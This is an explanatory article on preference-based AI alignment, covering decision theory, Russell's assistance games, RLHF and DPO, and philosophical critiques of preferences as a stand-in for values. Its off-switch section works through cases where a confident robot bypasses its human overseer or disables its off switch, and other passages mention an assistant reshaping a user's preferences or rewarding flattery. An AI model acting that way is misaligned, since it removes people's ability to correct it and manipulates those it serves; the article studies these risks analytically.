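# Preference satisfaction and human values in AI alignment, and the debate over formal and substantive rationality

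## What preferences, values and rationality mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Because "human values" is a vague phrase and engineers need something they can measure, much of the field works instead with human preferences, meaning what people choose or say they like better. On this approach, an AI system is aligned when it satisfies the preferences of the people it works for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who criticize the approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it preferentist and hold that it dominates both the theory and the practice of the field. They and other critics argue that people's preferences can differ from their values, and that the preferentist approach relies on a theory of rationality that offers no way to tell a good end from a bad one.

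Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to assess a short story she has written, and it gives two answers. One praises the story warmly. The other points out that the middle third repeats the opening and that all the characters talk alike. She reads both and picks the praise, though she has wanted for years to write well and would say so if asked. An assistant that satisfies the preference she has just shown will keep praising her, while one that serves what she cares about will tell her about the story's problems. Which assistant is aligned with her depends partly on what "preference" means, and the word has several meanings.

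### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that it is subjective because it always belongs to a person or group. So "Alice prefers tea to coffee" is a different kind of claim from "tea is better than coffee".

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. On the simplest rule of inference, if a person picks X from options that include Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. By this rule, the writer prefers praise. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference entirely through choice, which would have removed mental states from the subject, but most economists did not go that far.

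A case in the same encyclopedia entry shows how the rule can mislead. A man visiting a friend can have tea or go home, and he stays for tea. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He chose tea over going home the first time and going home over tea the second. He need not have changed his mind about tea or going home, because the second offer taught him something about his friend. An observer who knew only his choices would think he had contradicted himself.

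A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. It can concern options that nobody gets to choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery. A rater's choice between two AI answers is also a stated preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model towards the answers people prefer. One can treat a stated preference as another piece of behaviour or as a person's account of her own mind. When the writer clicks on the praise, she may mean that it is the better answer or merely that it is the one she would like to read tonight, and the click doesn't show which.

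An informed preference, or idealised preference, is what a person would prefer with full information and clear reasoning. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version adds a calm mood and thorough deliberation. The writer might well have picked the criticism if she had known that an editor would reject her story because of its middle third, and if she had not been tired and hopeful at midnight. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's informed preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

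### Rankings and the reasons behind them

A value here is something a person considers worth wanting or doing and can cite as a reason for a preference. For example, a writer may value writing well. That value could explain why the writer ranks one answer above another, but it is distinct from the ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasize this difference. A preference in the mathematical sense is an ordering of two options, which shows only that one is better, not why. This matters in practice because a ranking of two answers about one short story gives very little guidance about the next request, which might be for help with a job application, or with a letter of condolence where blunt editing would be out of place. Someone who knows why the writer wanted criticism of her story can make a decent guess about how to help with the letter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore regard preferences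 as something people construct from their reasons and values, not as the basic material.

Other accounts of preference are richer. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Hausman (2012) distinguishes four things English speakers mean by the word. They may mean that someone enjoys one thing more than another, as Hausman's dog enjoys ground beef more than dry food, or that someone judges one thing to be better than another. They may also mean favouring, as when a hiring policy gives one group a better chance, or simply choosing, as when a waiter asks whether a customer would prefer soup or salad.

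Hausman focuses on the judgements, which he calls comparative evaluations. Such an evaluation is partial if it ranks options by one criterion and total if it ranks them by every consideration the person judges relevant. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total ranking, she has to weigh the two against each other. He argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. These evaluations determine what a person chooses, unless she makes a mistake in carrying out her decision. They also take more thought than comparisons of enjoyment and leave more room for error.

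If Hausman is right about what a preference is, the writer's preference already includes her love of good writing, so long as she judged it relevant. This narrows the gap between preference and value considerably, and defenders of preferences in alignment have good reason to adopt his definition. But this sense of "preference", the one closest to a person's values, is also the hardest to observe. Nobody can infer a total evaluation from a click. The writer may have picked the answer she enjoyed more, or the one with the better tone, or she may have considered everything she cares about and weighed it wrongly.

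### Coherence and the utility theorem

Decision theory puts preferences into mathematical form. Write A ≽ B when a person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not; she is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person can compare any two options, though she may rank them as equal.
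- Transitivity: for any A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her comparisons line up in a single order.

Philosophers dispute both. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and she may not think them equally bad either. If preferences are just choices, they are still complete, because a person who must choose will choose something. But if preferences are judgements, she may not have made one about these two outcomes.

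The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options satisfy both axioms, each option can be given a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. The converse also holds. These numbers represent only the order of her preferences, so it makes no sense to average them. For example, a gamble with an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the options but raises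 the second gamble's average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the two gambles.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem with lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This number measures how far Bangkok lies along the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, rather than only its rank.

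The method works only on sufficiently orderly preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists three conditions besides completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C falls strictly between A and B, and another falls strictly between B and C. No option is so good or so bad that small chances of it swamp everything else.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields B with probability p and otherwise C.
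- Reduction: if two lotteries yield the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, the person is indifferent between them, however many stages each has.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

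*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), an explainer for alignment researchers, presents this as a conditional result: if certain assumptions about preferences hold, expected utility can represent them. The result doesn't prove that rational agents maximise expected utility, though many people think it does. According to the textbook, that conclusion needs two more premises, and the mathematics establishes neither. The first is that a rational person's preferences do meet the five conditions, and the second is that the function the theorem supplies is her true utility function.

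The theorem also provides no basis for comparing utilities between people. Two travellers may rank every holiday and every lottery the same way, even though one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Anyone who hopes to add up the preferences of many users needs another way to put them on a common scale.

The axioms also place no limit on what a person prefers. The traveller's numbers could apply to different options, with ruin (the loss of home, health and friends) replacing Cardiff, getting by replacing Bangkok, and a flourishing life replacing Amsterdam.

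| Utility | The traveller | The person who puts ruin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiff | Ruin |
| 3/4 | Bangkok | Getting by |
| 0 | Amsterdam | A flourishing life |

This second person can compare every pair of outcomes. She prefers ruin to getting by, getting by to flourishing, and, as transitivity requires, ruin to flourishing. A dealer can't lead her through a cycle of trades, because once she has ruin she won't trade it for either alternative. If she also ranks lotteries by these numbers, she meets all five conditions and is as coherent as the traveller. Decision theorists know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

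### Formal and substantive rationality

Formal rationality is coherence among a person's beliefs, preferences and choices, whatever their content. Structural and procedural rationality are closely related concepts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), someone is not formally rational if she intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do it, but does not intend to get on it.

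Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons to have some ends and not others. A person who bets her life savings on a horse race may be substantively irrational even if all her attitudes are coherent, because there are strong reasons against the bet.

The person who puts ruin first is formally rational, but most people would call her substantively irrational. The philosopher Bernard Williams and his critics disagree about whether she is really irrational if nothing she already wants gives her a reason to avoid ruin. The writer, by contrast, is formally irrational if she intends to improve her story, believes that she needs criticism to do it, and still will not choose any. If she sincerely believes that praise will make her a better writer, her attitudes may be coherent, and any mistake lies in how she has responded to the evidence.

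One common way of applying decision theory makes even the formal standard of rationality almost impossible to violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that if observers ascribe preferences solely on the basis of behaviour, they can interpret virtually anything a person does as an attempt to maximise expected utility. So an alignment researcher who assumes that a person's choices maximise something, and infers preferences from those choices, has not thereby shown that the person chose rationally.

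### Three claims about preferences and values

Discussions of alignment often run together three claims that need separate arguments.

One view is that preferences constitute a person's values. On this view, valuing good writing just means ranking some things above others, and the writer's apparent conflict between a preference and a value is really a conflict between two preferences, one for praise tonight and one for skill in ten years. Preferentism strictly needs only a weaker claim, that preferences represent values adequately even if values are something more than preferences.

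The claim that preferences are the right alignment target is separate from the claim that they constitute values. A target is what an AI system ought to conform to, rather than just evidence its designers use to find out what it should conform to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences (which Gabriel calls ideal), her interests, and values. Someone who doesn't believe that preferences constitute values might still accept them as the target out of respect for the writer's right to decide what she reads, or out of distrust of any company that offered to decide for her. And even if a person's values were nothing but her preferences, it would not follow that a machine should satisfy them, since, as Gabriel points out, people may want to use AI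 to harm others.

The most modest of the claims is that preferences are evidence of values. The writer's click is some evidence of what she cares about, and so is her dismay next month when three magazines turn the story down. Such evidence can mislead, and better evidence can outweigh it. If the click is the target, the assistant has succeeded as soon as it praises her, but if the click is evidence, the designers still have to work out what explains it. A design can also use preferences in both roles. In models called assistance games, a machine treats a person's choices as evidence of her underlying preferences, which remain the target.

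Preferentism combines the target claim with the claim that preferences constitute values or adequately represent them. An objection to one of the three claims can leave the others unaffected. Suppose studies find that people rate flattering answers above accurate ones. That would be a strong reason against treating such ratings as good evidence of what people value, and against training a model to maximise them. It would not refute the view that the right target is informed preference, because a defender of that view could reply that the raters were not informed.

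## The case for aligning AI with preferences

The view that a person's own preferences determine what is good for them came to AI from economics, where John Harsanyi gave an influential defence of it. His "principle of preference autonomy" holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He states it in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). De Vita, a critic of the principle, grants in *Individual preferences and social justice* that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics.

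Harsanyi was arguing partly against earlier utilitarians, who identified a person's good with happiness. He writes in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want real success and real friends, and would turn down a convincing illusion of either. Parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness rather than for the pleasure of having helped. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Under a preference theory, his choice can count as a good one, even though it was a bad one judged by pleasure alone.

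The principle also makes each person the final judge of what is good for them. To find out whether a drug user would be better off quitting, Harsanyi says, we have to learn the user's own well-considered judgement. If the user concludes that he would be better off continuing, we must accept it. Harsanyi does correct for factual mistakes, so the preferences that count are informed ones.

The philosopher Tim Scanlon objected that this gets things backwards, since people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them. Harsanyi replied that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who had no desire for company and could not enjoy it. His reply shows that what is good for a creature depends on what the creature is like. It is less clear that it depends on desire, because Harsanyi's creatures also lack the capacity to enjoy company. A better test would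 be a man who could enjoy friends but no longer wants any, and Harsanyi and Scanlon might well disagree about him.

### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed designing AI around human preferences. He criticised what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it, because people rarely manage to state their objectives completely. One of his examples is the software that chooses what to show people on social media. Its designers typically set it to maximise clicks, which it can do by making users more predictable as well as by finding things they like.

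Russell restates the three principles of his alternative in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. They are that the machine's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human preferences", that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, describe these preferences as a ranking of all the possible lives a person might go on to live, which obeys axioms such as transitivity. For the writer who picked the answer that praised her short story, the preference that matters on Russell's view is between a life in which she has a pleasant evening and never improves, and a life in which she has some unpleasant evenings and writes better stories. Her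 choice between the two answers is fairly weak evidence of how she ranks those lives.

This makes Russell's position harder to attack than a policy of giving people whatever they click on, because his machine ought to take into account the common objection that people often choose what they later regret. The drawback is that nobody can observe a person's ranking of whole lives. The machine has to infer it, so the second principle matters as much as the first.

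Russell points out that uncertainty about an objective should change what a machine does when more evidence may arrive, because the machine then has a reason to wait for the evidence or look for it. The machine can average over the possible objectives and treat the average as its goal only if it can never learn more.

Assistance games put this into mathematical form. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which gives the idea under its original name, defines a game between a human H and a robot R with a single reward function:

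R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching the human's actions. Both players try to maximise the same total reward, with later rewards discounted. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody has programmed either behaviour in as a goal.

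The human's best move in these games depends on what the robot currently believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this explicit by letting her strategy depend on the robot's beliefs as well as on the state of the world. For example, if the assistant thinks the writer only wants cheering up, she may do best to pick the harsher of two answers just to correct that belief.

Researchers have mostly studied assistance games in small settings. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten or fewer possible values of θ, small grid worlds, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* introduces an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values to get closer to the range of things a person might want from an assistant, though the number of possible rankings of whole lives would be larger still.

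### The off-switch argument

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off since, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that a machine unsure what people want can have a reason to let them turn it off.

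In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and suppose she knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
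|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one. So the robot defers, purely to satisfy her preferences. It has no separate rule about obedience and no instinct for self-preservation to suppress.

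Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. Write U for the value of the action to the human. If she always makes the right choice, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first is what the robot would lose by switching itself off and missing a good action, which is 6 in the example. The second is what it would lose by going ahead with a bad action, which is 8. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better.

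This depends on the human choosing correctly. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off if e is below about 43%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, however, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot will bypass her if e is above about 2%. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass anyone who might make the wrong choice.

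Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and think it is sometimes right. For example, they think it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates her preferences to the robot. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But a designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use.

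The proof also covers only one decision, in which the human's choice about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. The proof therefore shows that a machine built to satisfy preferences can also accept correction when it is uncertain and the person is a good enough judge, but not that it always will.

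### How training turns choices into rewards

RLHF applies a simpler version of the idea. Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is:

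P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. The predicted chance of choosing the answer with the higher reward is about 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training uses the same formula to estimate rewards from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer warm praise of a story to criticism of it, the best-fitting reward for the praise is about one unit higher than for the criticism.

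The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. It also gives the same reward whether a hundred raters each slightly prefer the praise or 73 love it and 27 can't stand it, because both groups produce the same percentage.

Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of a more general rule called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of choice in alignment research. It says that the probability of choosing an option c rises exponentially with its expected utility:

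P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliable the chooser is. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Unlike strict utility maximisation, this rule allows for human mistakes and predicts fewer of them when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same curve to model a human who sometimes misjudges whether to use the off switch. If she is unreliable enough that she lets an action worth +10 go ahead only 73% of the time, then by their formula she lets one worth −20 go ahead 12% of the time. Deferring to her in the earlier example is then worth about 3.4 instead of 6, but is still the robot's best option. However, the rule treats mistakes as noise around a person's real preferences, so if most raters share a bias towards flattery,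 it will assign flattery high utility.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of choices without a separate reward model. It raises the probability that the language model gives the answer the rater picked and lowers the probability of the other, relative to the model's behaviour before this training. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces an answer's reward with the change in its probability (on a logarithmic scale). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO share the assumption that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well enough for a machine to optimise it.

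Neither method fully carries out Russell's proposal. His machine learns what a particular person wants while it is working for her. In ordinary RLHF, most of the learning happens before she uses the model and comes from other people's choices. The reward model also produces a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. A model trained this way may still ask the writer what kind of comments she wants, if raters preferred responses containing such questions. But it would ask because those responses scored well, not because it had calculated that her reply was worth waiting for.

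### Four arguments for preferences

Harsanyi's principle and Russell's design both focus on satisfying people's preferences, but people could design a machine to serve other things instead, such as their health, their duties or what philosophers think makes a good life. Four main arguments favor preferences, though they don't all support the same kind of preference.

The argument from authority is that a person's life is hers to run. Sparks and Wright, who favour an Aristotelian alternative, illustrate its appeal with a man they call Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his friends, in perfect consistency with what he says he wants. An AI system that decided his true goal was a moderate amount of money, well used, would be giving him a goal he plainly rejects. But they add that Ebenezer may have complete authority over his goals without having authority over how much help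 he gets with them. A friend can accept that he wants to work every weekend and still decline to cover for him at his daughter's wedding. Even so, people's authority over their goals is a serious constraint on any rival view, because a system that overrules people about what they want is no longer helping them with their own projects.

A second argument appeals to neutrality between ways of life. De Vita gives the example of choosing which of two people in similar circumstances should get a basket of goods, when one of them tends to drink. Neutrality rules out choosing the other person on the ground that temperance is a better preference than drunkenness. The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant whose users include monks, gamblers and parents of small children. If the assistant helps each of them get what they want, its designers don't have to rank these users' ways of life. This neutrality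 is limited, because someone still has to decide whose preferences count and how to weigh them when they conflict, and a person's preferences can't settle those questions.

Preferences are also easier to measure than most of the alternatives. Harsanyi says this is one of the main reasons economists gave up happiness, which is open only to introspection, while choices are public. This has a practical advantage for AI developers, because a rater can compare two answers in a minute, and there is no comparable way to find out which one contributes more to a good life. But this argument supports revealed and stated preferences, which Harsanyi thought were often mistaken. He calls informed preferences "theoretical constructs" that nobody observes directly, and the same is true of Russell's preferences over whole lives. So defenders of preferences lose much of the argument from measurement if they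 answer every awkward case by appealing to what people would choose if they knew more, instead of what they actually choose.

The final argument is distrust of anyone who claims to know better. Unlike the argument from authority, it applies even if some people really are wiser about how others should live. Nobody has a reliable way to identify those people, and those who volunteer may have interests of their own. De Vita rejects Harsanyi's principle but thinks its strength lies in this resistance to paternalism. People are unwilling to let officials distribute resources according to what they think everyone ought to want. An AI company is in a similar position to those officials, but it is less accountable to the public and has a product to sell. If the writer's assistant withholds the praise she asks for because the company has a theory of what makes a good writer, she depends on the company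 being right, whereas any mistake in asking for praise would have been her own.

This argument is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because a critic can agree that people often want the wrong things and still not want a company to correct them.

### Harmful and changing preferences

Russell doesn't think that an AI system should satisfy a preference for other people to suffer simply because its user has it. Sparks and Wright note that he rejects what he calls "loyal" AI, which would help its owner do things that harm others. His first principle covers human preferences in general, so the victim's preferences count too. If a man asks for help finding an ex-partner who is hiding from him, the system must also consider her wish not to be found.

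Counting everyone's preferences isn't always enough. Suppose 10,000 people would each gain 0.01 units of utility from watching one man's public humiliation, and he would lose 50. The total gain is 100, so a machine that adds up preferences will humiliate him. Sen and Williams complain that adding utilities treats people the way statistics on national petrol consumption treat individual petrol tanks, and this case supports their complaint. Harsanyi's answer, as de Vita reports it, is to leave out clearly antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because utilitarian morality rests on human compassion. That gives the right result, but it does so by appealing to compassion to overrule the sadist's preferences. Harsanyi can still say that a person's preferences determine what is good *for him*, but not that they determine what anyone should help him to get.

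The open problems Russell lists for his approach include how to handle the preferences of evil individuals and how to compare one person's preferences with another's. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) add in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people with different preferences, each may have a reason to mislead it. They study a game in which people first choose among options for themselves and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose something she likes less, which reduces the temptation without necessarily removing it.

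Preferences also change, so Russell asks how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences will be different later, and how to make sure that an AI system has no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, an assistant could please the writer more reliably by gradually persuading her that her stories are already good enough, and it would then be satisfying her preferences perfectly.

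Russell's broad notion of preference gives him part of an answer. If the machine serves her present ranking of possible lives, and she now gives a low rank to a life in which she has been talked into lowering her ambitions, it has a reason not to lead her into one. According to Sparks and Wright, he also considers meta-preferences, or preferences about what one's own preferences should be. She may want to become someone who enjoys criticism, and a machine could help with that. But it isn't clear why her present ranking should have authority over the one she will have at sixty, and the basic assistance game can't help answer that question. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fixes θ for the whole game, so the human never changes her mind about what she wants.

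### How common the practice is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how far alignment research relies on preferences. They started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers then read each paper and answered 13 questions about how it treated values.

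They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Although 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 90% treated values as measurable. Utility maximisation was part of the technical method in 87%, and 91% didn't say which group's values they meant. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many raters supplied their preference data.

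Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between readers of around 85%, although their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, so the 82% is among the better-supported results. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated values as static should be given little weight.

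The choice of starting papers matters more, because papers that cite them are more likely than other alignment papers to use preferences. All four are standard references for learning from human feedback, and one has "human preferences" in its title. The sample also favours widely cited work and stops in 2024. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and do not claim it is complete. It is good evidence about the influential research that developed around RLHF, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

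The 82% figure also doesn't show whether the researchers considered preferences the right target or only the most convenient evidence, because the question was only whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. Some of them were careful about this distinction. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, the developers who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions say their method aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

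Smart and colleagues also found papers in which researchers had another language model choose between the answers because they considered human raters too slow, expensive or unreliable. This keeps the mathematics of preference learning and the convenience of measurement, but it is much harder to defend by appeal to each person's authority over her own life, because the preferences in the data are no longer any person's.

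## The case that preferences are an unreliable measure of values

The critics' case starts from an ordinary fact about motivation, which is that people's values are not the only things that lead them to prefer one option to another. In steps, it runs:

1. A person's values are among the causes of her preferences.
2. Habit, false beliefs, the framing of a choice, fear and a narrow range of options are also among the causes, and any of them can push against her values.
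3. Formal rationality requires her preferences to fit together. It does not require her values to win when something else pushes the other way.
4. So her preferences can be coherent and still go against her values.
5. So preferences can reflect values even though values do not constrain them.

A preference reflects a value if learning of the preference should change an observer's estimate of whether the person holds the value. A value constrains preferences if holding it rules some of them out. A preference can reflect a value that doesn't constrain it, just as a woman's accent is good evidence of where she grew up even though growing up in Glasgow doesn't rule out any accent.

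Suppose Tom values his oldest friendship. Most Fridays his friend invites him to dinner across town, but Tom stays in and watches television, a habit he formed over the winter. He wrongly believes the invitations are only polite, and they always end with "no worries if you're tired". He is nervous around his friend's new colleagues, and the last bus home leaves so early that he would get at most forty minutes of company. His preferences are still consistent, since he prefers staying in to going out, going out to working late, and staying in to working late.

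Tom's choices do reflect his friendship. When his friend was in hospital, Tom visited every day, which he wouldn't have done for an acquaintance. Even the Fridays he stays home are some evidence of whether he values the friendship. Suppose that people who value such a friendship stay in on 60% of Fridays, and people who don't stay in on 90%. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance that Tom values the friendship at 40% after one Friday at home, and at about 2% after ten if she treats them as independent. But if the same false belief keeps him in every week, she has learned hardly more from the ten than from the first.

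A defender of preferences might dispute premise 3. The axioms of decision theory support it, since they concern only rankings and lotteries, but many philosophers think coherence also requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do. Tom can stay in and still meet this requirement if he thinks that friendship matters a great deal but that rest matters more tonight. He violates it if he judges that he ought to go and stays in anyway. Yet he could become coherent either by going or by deciding that he doesn't have to, and coherence alone gives him no reason to choose going.

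The argument holds, but it shows only that preferences can differ from values. Preferences may still be a good enough measure of values. How much the argument matters depends on how often the two differ and whether better measurement would remove the difference.

### Commitment and the single ranking

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists give a person a single preference ordering and take it, as the need arises, to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what ought to be done and describe what he actually does. Sen writes that such a person may be rational in the limited sense that his choices are consistent, but if he has no use for the distinctions between these things, he must be "a bit of a fool".

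*Rational Fools* contrasts two ways people depart from self-interest. Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. If hearing about torture makes someone ill, she will feel better for having helped to stop it. Commitment does not depend on her own welfare. She may feel no worse for knowing about the torture, but still think it wrong and be ready to act against it at some cost to herself.

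An observer who sees only a person's choices will find it hard to tell whether she acts from enjoyment or from duty. Suppose a woman spends every Saturday sorting tins at a food bank. She finds it dull and cold, and does it because she thinks somebody must. An AI assistant that took her choices as a guide to what makes her happy might conclude that she enjoys the work and find her a second food bank for Sundays.

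According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, Sen credited Harsanyi with an advance for giving people two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. But two orderings give no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Sen therefore proposed that moral judgements involve "rankings of preference rankings". The volunteer has one ranking by comfort, which puts a Saturday in bed first, and another by duty, which puts the food bank first. She can also rank these rankings, and may think it better to be someone who acts on duty, a judgement that neither of the original rankings contains.

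A preferentist can answer part of Sen's argument with Hausman's total comparative evaluations. These include every consideration a person judges relevant, so a single ranking can reflect both the volunteer's sense of duty and her cold hands. That ranking will predict what she does, but it will be a poor measure of how well off she is, because it puts first an option that leaves her worse off. Sen's argument is therefore strongest against anyone who uses one ranking both to predict people's choices and to decide what would be good for them. A preferentist who makes no claim about welfare can accept it.

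### Adaptive preferences

Commitment shows that people can prefer things for reasons other than their own good. Another problem is that what people want can depend on which options they believe they have. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes*, an essay in the collection that Sen and Williams edited. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If someone then keeps the grapes from him, he loses nothing as measured by preference satisfaction. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he would never get them, so it would be odd to use his preferences to justify withholding them.

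Some preferences change with a person's circumstances without being adaptive in this sense. A farm worker who moves to the city may learn that she likes it, and if she has really learned something, she will still like it after she moves back. If her preferences reverse each time she moves, Elster suspects resignation. He also distinguishes adaptation from deliberate efforts to want less, such as a Stoic's training. Adaptation happens without the person noticing and tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. It also doesn't require a manipulator. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster thinks the subjects adapt because constant frustration is hard to live with.

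He tentatively proposes a test. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available and P₂ her strict preferences when another set is. Her preferences pass if there are no options x and y such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

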